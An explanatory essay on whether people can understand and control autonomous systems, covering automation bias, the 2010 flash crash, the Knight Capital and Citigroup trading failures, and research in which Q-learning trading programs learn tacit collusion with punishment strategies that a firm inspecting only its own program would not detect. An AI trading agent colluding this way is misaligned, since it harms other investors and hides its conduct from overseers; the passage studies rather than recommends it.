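# Can people keep understanding and controlling autonomous AI systems in trading, surveillance, public decisions and the home?

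## What it means to understand, control and trust an autonomous system

A semi-autonomous system chooses and carries out some actions by itself while a person approves them, watches, or stands ready to stop it. Examples include trading programs, face recognition tools, software that scores benefit claims, driver assistance in cars, and AI agents (AI models with tools that let them place orders, run code or send messages). People use these systems to avoid attending to every step, but this is safe only while someone can tell when a step is wrong and intervene. Can people still do that as the systems get faster and take on more?

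A small case from 2016 illustrates most of the problem. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot, which steers the car but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote the email he wrote afterwards: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls, which he knew was not a recommended use. McNeill presumably understood the system better than most drivers, and he had the wheel and brake in front of him, but he had stopped paying attention because the car's driving had given him no reason to.

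For oversight, understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do and explain what it has done. Someone can have one ability without the other. A driver can predict that the car will slow for the vehicle ahead without knowing how it does so, and an engineer with the logs can explain a failure that nobody predicted. Control means being able to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system rises and falls with its reliability at the task. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that reliance should also track the limits of the particular situation, so a driver who rightly relies on a car on a clear motorway may be wrong to do so in fog. People can also trust too little, as when they reject a tool that does the job better than they do.

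The term "meaningful human control" often covers both understanding and control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013 in a report on British weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take it to require that people understand how a system decides and that their interventions work, though they admit that there is no universally accepted definition. The second requirement is more useful and easier to recognize in practice. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion and the software does not let the correction take effect, the doctor has no control, even if the manual describes a way to make corrections.

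A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, so the action waits if the person isn't paying attention. A human on the loop, as McNeill was, watches while the system acts by itself and can intervene, so the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. Requiring approval is often safer, but a person who approves everything unread is only nominally in the loop. Liu and Xu would set the level of human control by risk, with full autonomy for routine work such as data entry, human supervision of the machine's proposals in content moderation, and a human decision for surgical robots and weapons. That seems sensible, but it doesn't cover actions that are both risky and too fast for a person to judge.

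### Wiener, Samuel and the speed of machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), focused on speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine that works faster than its users may finish its task long before they have worked out how it was doing it, and by then their criticism is of no use. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked.

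An off switch does not guarantee control, because the person in charge of a fast machine may not know when to press it until it is too late. Wiener compared this person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body sends back no information about where the limbs are. The delay can last months. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

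Wiener thought that machines that learn made this worse. The checkers programs of the day reviewed records of past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that their makers no longer fully controlled them, and that designers and operators of such programs can no longer see many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

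Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of those checkers programs, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", that it has no will, and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

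Much of Samuel's argument does not address Wiener's concern. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it causes trouble because it does exactly what its owner asked for. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener's is about how long people need to find out where those aims lead, so they can both be right. They do disagree about what "put in" means. A programmer whose program beats him at checkers put the play in, in the sense that he wrote the rules from which it followed, but he could not have predicted the moves, and an overseer needs to be able to predict what a system will do.

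Samuel's view of the danger stayed the same. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much for human progress. In another draft of that paper, Samuel guessed that Wiener would have worried a good deal more had he foreseen how far computers would come. The benefits are real, but they do not answer the argument about timing, because a technology can do a great deal of good and still move too fast for the people who are meant to be watching it.

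### Bainbridge and the operator who is out of practice

Wiener's overseer is too slow, and 23 years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described one who is also out of practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but then leave the operators every task the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both jobs harder.

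Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Skill and knowledge of the plant both fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that. Takeovers also require more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, and the operators are out of practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation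 would not have.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. So an alarm has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even full attention is not enough if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, because the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough.

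She proposed several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is out of control. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Processes that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training people.

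The problem has persisted beyond the control rooms of the 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch considered her ironies still unresolved after decades of research and accident reports. He also cites an experiment in which Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers' tendency to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, an attitude that could lead to removing people altogether. It argues that few of engineers' usual solutions, including training, procedures and automation, would work without people's ability to adapt.

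### How many errors get through

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Let p be the system's error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong, and let d be the overseer's catch rate, the share of those errors that the overseer notices and stops. Errors then get through at the rate

p(1 − d).

In an invented example, a program makes 10,000 payments a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. An overseer who catches 90% of the errors lets 20 through. The supplier then delivers a version that gets only 0.5% of payments wrong, a quarter of the previous rate. How much the improvement is worth depends on whether d, the share of errors the overseer catches, changes with the new version.

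| Version | Error rate p | Errors in 10,000 payments | Catch rate d | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| New, overseer as alert as before | 0.5% | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| New, overseer less alert | 0.5% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| New, overseer barely looking | 0.5% | 50 | 40% | 30 |

If the catch rate slips from 90% to 60%, the gain is gone, and if it slips further, the better program does more damage than the worse one. In general, when p falls by some factor, the share of errors that the overseer misses can grow by the same factor before the benefit disappears. But once the program's own error rate drops below 0.2%, the old rate of errors that the overseer missed, the new version does less damage than the old one even without an overseer.

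We can expect d to fall because, according to Bainbridge, operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. An overseer of the old program encounters an error every 50 payments and stays in practice, but with the new program it is only every 200. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if the supplier fixed the obvious ones first. Bainbridge gives no formula for the drop in d, so its size has to be measured, and it surely differs from task to task.

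d also accounts for Wiener's point about time, because an error noticed after the money has gone counts as a miss. An overseer of the old program who notices 90% of the errors, but can stop only half of those in time, has a catch rate of 45% and lets 110 of the 200 through. The formula is crude in other ways, since it counts a wrong payment of £5 the same as one of £50,000 and ignores the correct payments that a nervous overseer blocks.

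### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. Following a wrong instruction is an error of commission, and failing to act because no alert came is an error of omission. In a flight simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The percentages do not show how many pilots never checked the other instruments and how many checked them but believed the checklist anyway.

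Jovchevski and colleagues think it matters whether people who follow a machine have seen the evidence against it. They call it weak automation bias when people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong automation bias when people have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Their example of the weak form is a study in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no software advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Their example of the strong form is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with an AI system's help. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own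 view for the system's, which improved the result 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times.

A good objection to calling the pathologists biased is that an unsure expert who knows the system is usually right may be quite reasonable to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how well reliance matches the system's reliability, not on the user's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, knows that the scoring system has seen few such applicants, and accepts its high-risk label anyway because it has generally served him well. The loan officer seems biased, since he ignored a specific reason for doubt. The pathology result is weaker evidence of bias, because the experimenters did not control for the experts' confidence, and 29 against 38 is not far from an even split.

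Jovchevski and colleagues apply neither label to people whose workload or system design puts the contrary evidence out of practical reach. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone with seconds per decision needs more time or fewer decisions, while someone who does not look at the evidence needs a reason to look. For someone who looks at the evidence but still defers to the system, another display of the same evidence will probably do little.

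Three questions need answering about any autonomous system, whether it trades shares, picks out a suspect or drives a car. Could the people in charge tell why it acted as it did? Could they stop or correct it in time? Did their trust in it match how reliable it was at that task?

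## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and Citigroup

Financial markets are a good place to ask these questions first because regulators have reconstructed several trading failures almost minute by minute. In algorithmic trading, a program decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, that such programs are hard to control because they react extremely fast, can be copied on a large scale, act independently and adapt. The programs at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and Citigroup's mistaken share sale in 2022 followed fixed rules and did not learn, but speed and poor supervision were enough to cause the damage.

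### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered. At 2:40 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.91% below the previous day's close. A few minutes later it was 9.16% below, according to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that month. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

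The staffs of the two agencies published their explanation that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced the crash to the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that was worth about $50,000 per contract at the time. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Reuters later identified as Waddell & Reed according to Fortune (2015), started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' description of the program's rule. It aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In other words,

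contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute.

The rule makes the program sell slowly in a quiet market and faster in a busy one, on the assumption that high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. For example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the buyers resell at once, volume might double to 40,000, and the program would then sell 3,600 even though nobody new wants to own any. One of the report's lessons, which Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints, is that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) when prices are volatile.

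High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the E-mini contracts at first. So did arbitrageurs, who sold the matching shares and so carried the selling into the stock market. But firms that buy and sell within the day never hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined net position stayed below 6,000 contracts throughout the four days studied, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have used those up in about 23 seconds.

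At that moment Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when the orders waiting to execute would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades execute. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts the day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

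The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, but even without a diagnosis it gave buyers time to place orders and stopped the remaining sell orders from executing against an almost empty market. One event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But the price recovered after the market reopened even though the fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, which is hard to explain if the size of the sale was the whole problem.

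The futures pause had worked partly because the E-mini trades on only one platform, so orders had nowhere else to go. Individual shares did not get the same protection. The New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdown triggered for the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but other venues kept trading the share. CME Group, in its account of the day, describes orders moving to venues that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the *Review of Futures Markets*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

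Using account-level records, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price movements during the flash crash as on the three days before. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. These results describe groups of accounts, so one firm's program may still have behaved unusually. But a supervisor watching the high-frequency traders for unusual behaviour might well have seen none, because their ordinary trading was enough to contribute to the crash when combined with an unusually large sale. Each firm could have fully understood its own program and still been unable to predict how all the programs would behave together.

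The cause is still in dispute. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Fortune describes this as the first time US regulators had blamed market manipulation for any part of the crash. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao's program had run for over two hours before the steep fall and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the CFTC (2016) announced an order finding that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

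$200 million is small next to the $1.9 billion of contracts that the fund's program sold in 13 minutes, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since fake sell orders can scare off buyers without trading. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen, in a study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its sell orders were of that kind. The day after the report came out, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and he also mentioned bad economic news from Europe and buyers who were already scarce. His view still seems the best reading, since the spoofing, the thin market and the fund's sale could each have made the others worse. The time it took to explain the crash matters more for oversight. The regulators' staffs released preliminary findings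 within two weeks, but even with legal powers and full trading records they needed almost five months for their full account, and the authorities didn't add Sarao to it until almost five years after the crash.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Nobody was in charge of the whole system in the flash crash. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, owned the program, the servers and the connection to the market, but still took about 45 minutes to stop its own orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains why.

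Knight's order router received a customer's order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

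This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then, in 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old, so that the setting would start the new function instead. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

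From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so for almost an hour and a half someone could have fixed the fault before it lost Knight any money.

After the market opened, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market even after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's software detected that the orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

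Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account holding them also collected trades from other sources. Their monitoring screen fell behind when volume was high and had no automatic alerts. It showed positions without their limits, so viewers had to remember each limit. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault.

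The team then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, perhaps because it was in its first day of use and seemed the likely cause. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Bainbridge had warned about operators who must take over a process they no longer know well, and probably few people at Knight had thought much about a function retired nine years earlier. But they could have stopped the losses without understanding the fault, by disconnecting the router. The SEC criticized Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

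By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others (that is, sold shares it did not own). Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million. The average cost of delay was therefore

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute,

or about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a decision to disconnect after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This is only an average, because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares, and the minutes after the failed fix were probably more expensive than the first ones.

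An automatic limit could have stopped the orders far sooner and saved the firm. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that was collecting the unwanted positions, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders, so a person had to notice the problem and act. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit within about a second.

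Knight had also had a similar failure before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a check to a list, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London broker-dealer had many more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms behave in UK markets, gives the timeline. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value. Each unit of the index was worth over $7,600, so the system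 created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the amount before placing the order. The field they looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but it would be unfair to blame the error on carelessness alone, because the field the trader checked appeared to confirm the intended amount.

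A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which are limits a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override. The soft warning about the size of the whole basket would have been the most useful, but because of the missing price feed it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final box gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

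In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, the final box looks like contrary evidence within easy reach. The FCA does not establish whether the trader read the number, so we can't tell whether he or she failed to look or decided to proceed anyway. The long list is closer to a failure of design, because few people would read 711 lines in the middle of a trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of UK financial firms, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the pop-ups were of limited use as a control because traders could easily click through them.

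The basket then went to a program that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
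| No control stopped the orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The automatic controls and the lucky rejections stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining 6% was still more than 400 times the size of the order the trader had meant to place. Because the program was spreading the sales over a whole day, it had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, just under 14 minutes after trading began. If the program had been built to sell everything at once, there would have been almost nothing left to cancel.

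Even so, the order pushed an index of continental European shares down by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute the order was live.

Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the trader's orders. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Its staff had noticed the market falling and were phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find the cause, although their own alerts showed it. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

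The trader who had made the mistake was also the one who caught it. At 9:07 the trader checked a separate risk system, expecting a positive position of about $1 billion, and found a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. This check worked because the trader knew roughly what the number should be and the system calculated it from different data. The staff on the covering desk had more alerts but didn't know what number to expect.

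The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, describes the Prudential Regulation Authority's fine as its first under its algorithmic trading rules. The regulator and Citigroup's own auditors had raised concerns about the firm's controls since 2018. In May 2018, a mishandled order cost the firm $2.7 million, partly because its monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size. By the end of May 2022, Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its reviews identified. It told the authority it intended to fix the rest before the end of 2025.

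### Pre-trade limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

Firms and exchanges can stop a bad order at several points. A pre-trade limit rejects an order before it reaches the market, for instance because it is too large or repeats an earlier one. A kill switch immediately halts one system or all of one firm's activity, and a circuit breaker pauses trading in a security or a whole market when prices move too far. The controls that clearly worked in these cases, the CME's pause and Citigroup's hard blocks and suspensions, acted without anyone noticing a problem first. Bainbridge recommended this kind of automatic response for processes that can fail within seconds.

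Kill switches usually depend on a person to use them, which limits the time they save. At Citigroup, about ten minutes passed between the first sales and the trader's discovery that something was wrong. Cancelling the order then took three and a half minutes and several attempts. A perfect kill switch would have saved only those three and a half minutes, about a quarter of the total. At Knight, by contrast, senior staff saw the problem at the opening, so a switch and an instruction to use it could have saved most of the money. A firm can also make the switch automatic. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses or gains passed a limit, but the router had no such software.

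In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to have automatic limits of this kind. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. They must also review their controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify them every year.

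Knight was already subject to this rule in August 2012, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

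The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring and the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Regulators can require firms to employ monitors, but it is much harder to require that the monitors notice problems. Citigroup set up its second monitoring team in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent real-time monitoring, and that team sent the late email.

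Circuit breakers have changed more. After the flash crash, US exchanges began a pilot scheme that paused trading in single shares. In April 2013 a second pilot, Limit Up-Limit Down, began to replace it, and the SEC made the new scheme permanent in 2019. Trades in a share must now stay within a band around its recent average price, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge. These pauses apply on every exchange, which deals with the problem that sent Accenture to one cent. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. On 6 May 2010 the index was down 8.58% at its worst, so today's rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

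All of these controls also stop legitimate trades, and how often depends on where people set the limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order in a share once the price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, the firm raised the threshold to 15%. That was a reasonable response to many false alarms, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years. During the 2022 incident the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

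Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and it stood at $4 billion in 2022. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have cancelled all $444 billion before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the incident. Its staff had had nine years to copy the setting from New York. Doing so required neither quick reactions nor any understanding of the trading program beyond the fact that nobody on the London desk should ever sell that much at once.

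## Trading programs that learn their own strategies

Investigators could trace the losses at Knight and Citigroup to old code, a missing limit and a number in the wrong field, because people had written the programs' rules. When a program learns to trade, nobody writes the trading rule. In reinforcement learning, the developer decides what counts as a reward, usually profit, and the program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn the reward. A developer who uses a large language model (LLM) to trade describes the goal in ordinary words, and the model decides on an order using that description and what it learned in training. Both kinds of program find their own strategy for a goal that people set, as the checkers programs of Wiener's day found moves that their programmers had not foreseen.

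Trading programs that learn their own strategies are harder to understand and control when several share a market. The Wharton School economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that studying each program alone is not enough, because each adapts to a market that includes the others. The flash crash showed a similar problem among programs with fixed rules, but those programs behaved the same way from one day to the next.

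### How Q-learning works

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number for every combination of a situation, called a state, and an action. The number estimates the total profit from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action the program changes one number in the table:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)].

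Here s is the state the program was in, x is the action it took, and π is the profit it received. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest number in the table for that state over all actions x′. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest experience gets, so a program with a high α both learns and forgets quickly.

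Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95, and the table gives 1,000 for buying 150 units in some state. The program buys 150 units and earns 40, and the highest number for the next state is 1,020. The latest experience is worth 40 + 0.95 × 1,020 = 1,009, so the new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,009 = 1,000.09. If the same trade had lost 60, the estimate would have fallen to 999.09. Either way, a single trade changes the estimate only slightly, and the table takes shape over millions of trades.

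The program usually picks the action with the highest number, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. The chance of a random pick shrinks over time. Once that chance is close to zero, the number for an action the program no longer chooses stops changing, even if the number is wrong. This causes much of what goes wrong in the experiments below.

### Two routes to collusion

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs into a simulated market. In every period a new short-lived asset trades, and two speculators know its true value. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores news and buys more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders but cannot tell them apart, and sets the price using what it has learned from past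 data.

A speculator earns the gap between value and price on each unit. But buying pushes the price towards the true value, which shrinks the gap for both speculators. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than usual and each unit bought raises the price by 0.002, roughly the figure in one of the paper's main set-ups. Leaving out the noise, the paper's formulas for competition and for a cartel give the first two rows of this table, and the third follows from the same price rule.

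| What the speculators do | First buys | Second buys | Price rises by | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 167 | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Act as a cartel | 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| First breaks ranks | 188 | 125 | 0.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Both do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human cartels usually deal with that temptation by talking to each other. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that had no way to communicate and measured where their profits fell between the two benchmarks:

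Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. With little noise in the market, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulation sessions, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

The programs reached this outcome with what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each one traded cautiously as long as the last price looked normal for the asset's value, and aggressively after a price that was too far off. Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one trained program to trade too much for a single period. It profited at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost by it. The researchers also disturbed the price from outside. The programs ignored a very small disturbance and reacted about equally strongly to medium and large ones, as expected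 under a trigger strategy. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from what the programs could observe. The programs could then no longer learn the punishment, and Δ fell to zero.

Each program has only a table of numbers, with no representation of a rival or a threat, but the programs can still learn to trade cautiously and to punish large price moves by trading aggressively. Early on, when they all act mostly at random, aggressive trading pays best, so they learn to do that. As they stop choosing at random, they all trade aggressively, prices move a lot and profits are poor, so the numbers for the states that follow a large price move fall. Aggressive trading after a normal price leads to those states, so its number falls too. Eventually it drops below the number for cautious trading, and the programs switch. After a large price move, aggressive trading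 still has the highest number, so the programs continue to punish such moves.

When noise is high, a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did, so a price trigger cannot work. Profits were still well above the competitive level, for a different reason. If an aggressive trade does badly because of noise, the program lowers its estimate of that action and stops choosing it, so it never corrects the error. If the trade gets lucky, the program keeps choosing it until the luck averages out. Aggressive trades have the most variable results, so the programs abandon them and both end up trading cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade too much in this market, the other did not react. They call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

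A lower α makes the learning less biased and brings profits closer to the competitive level, so better technology could in principle counter the second route. A single speculator gains by switching to a better learner while its rival keeps a crude one, but both earn less if both switch. When an extension of the experiment let the programs choose their own α, they tended to settle on higher, cruder values.

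The extra profit comes from other investors' losses. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 per period on average, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108 in total. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less closely, and it became harder to trade without moving them.

A supervisor would have trouble seeing any of this. Each program's table in these simulations holds 46,500 numbers, one for each combination of 3,100 states and 15 possible actions. Anyone with access to the table could look up exactly what the program will do next, which is far more than an overseer can expect from most AI systems. But no entry is marked as a punishment, and the researchers needed controlled experiments on both programs together to find the punishment. A firm that examined only its own program would see cautious, profitable orders.

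### Manipulation by programs that plan

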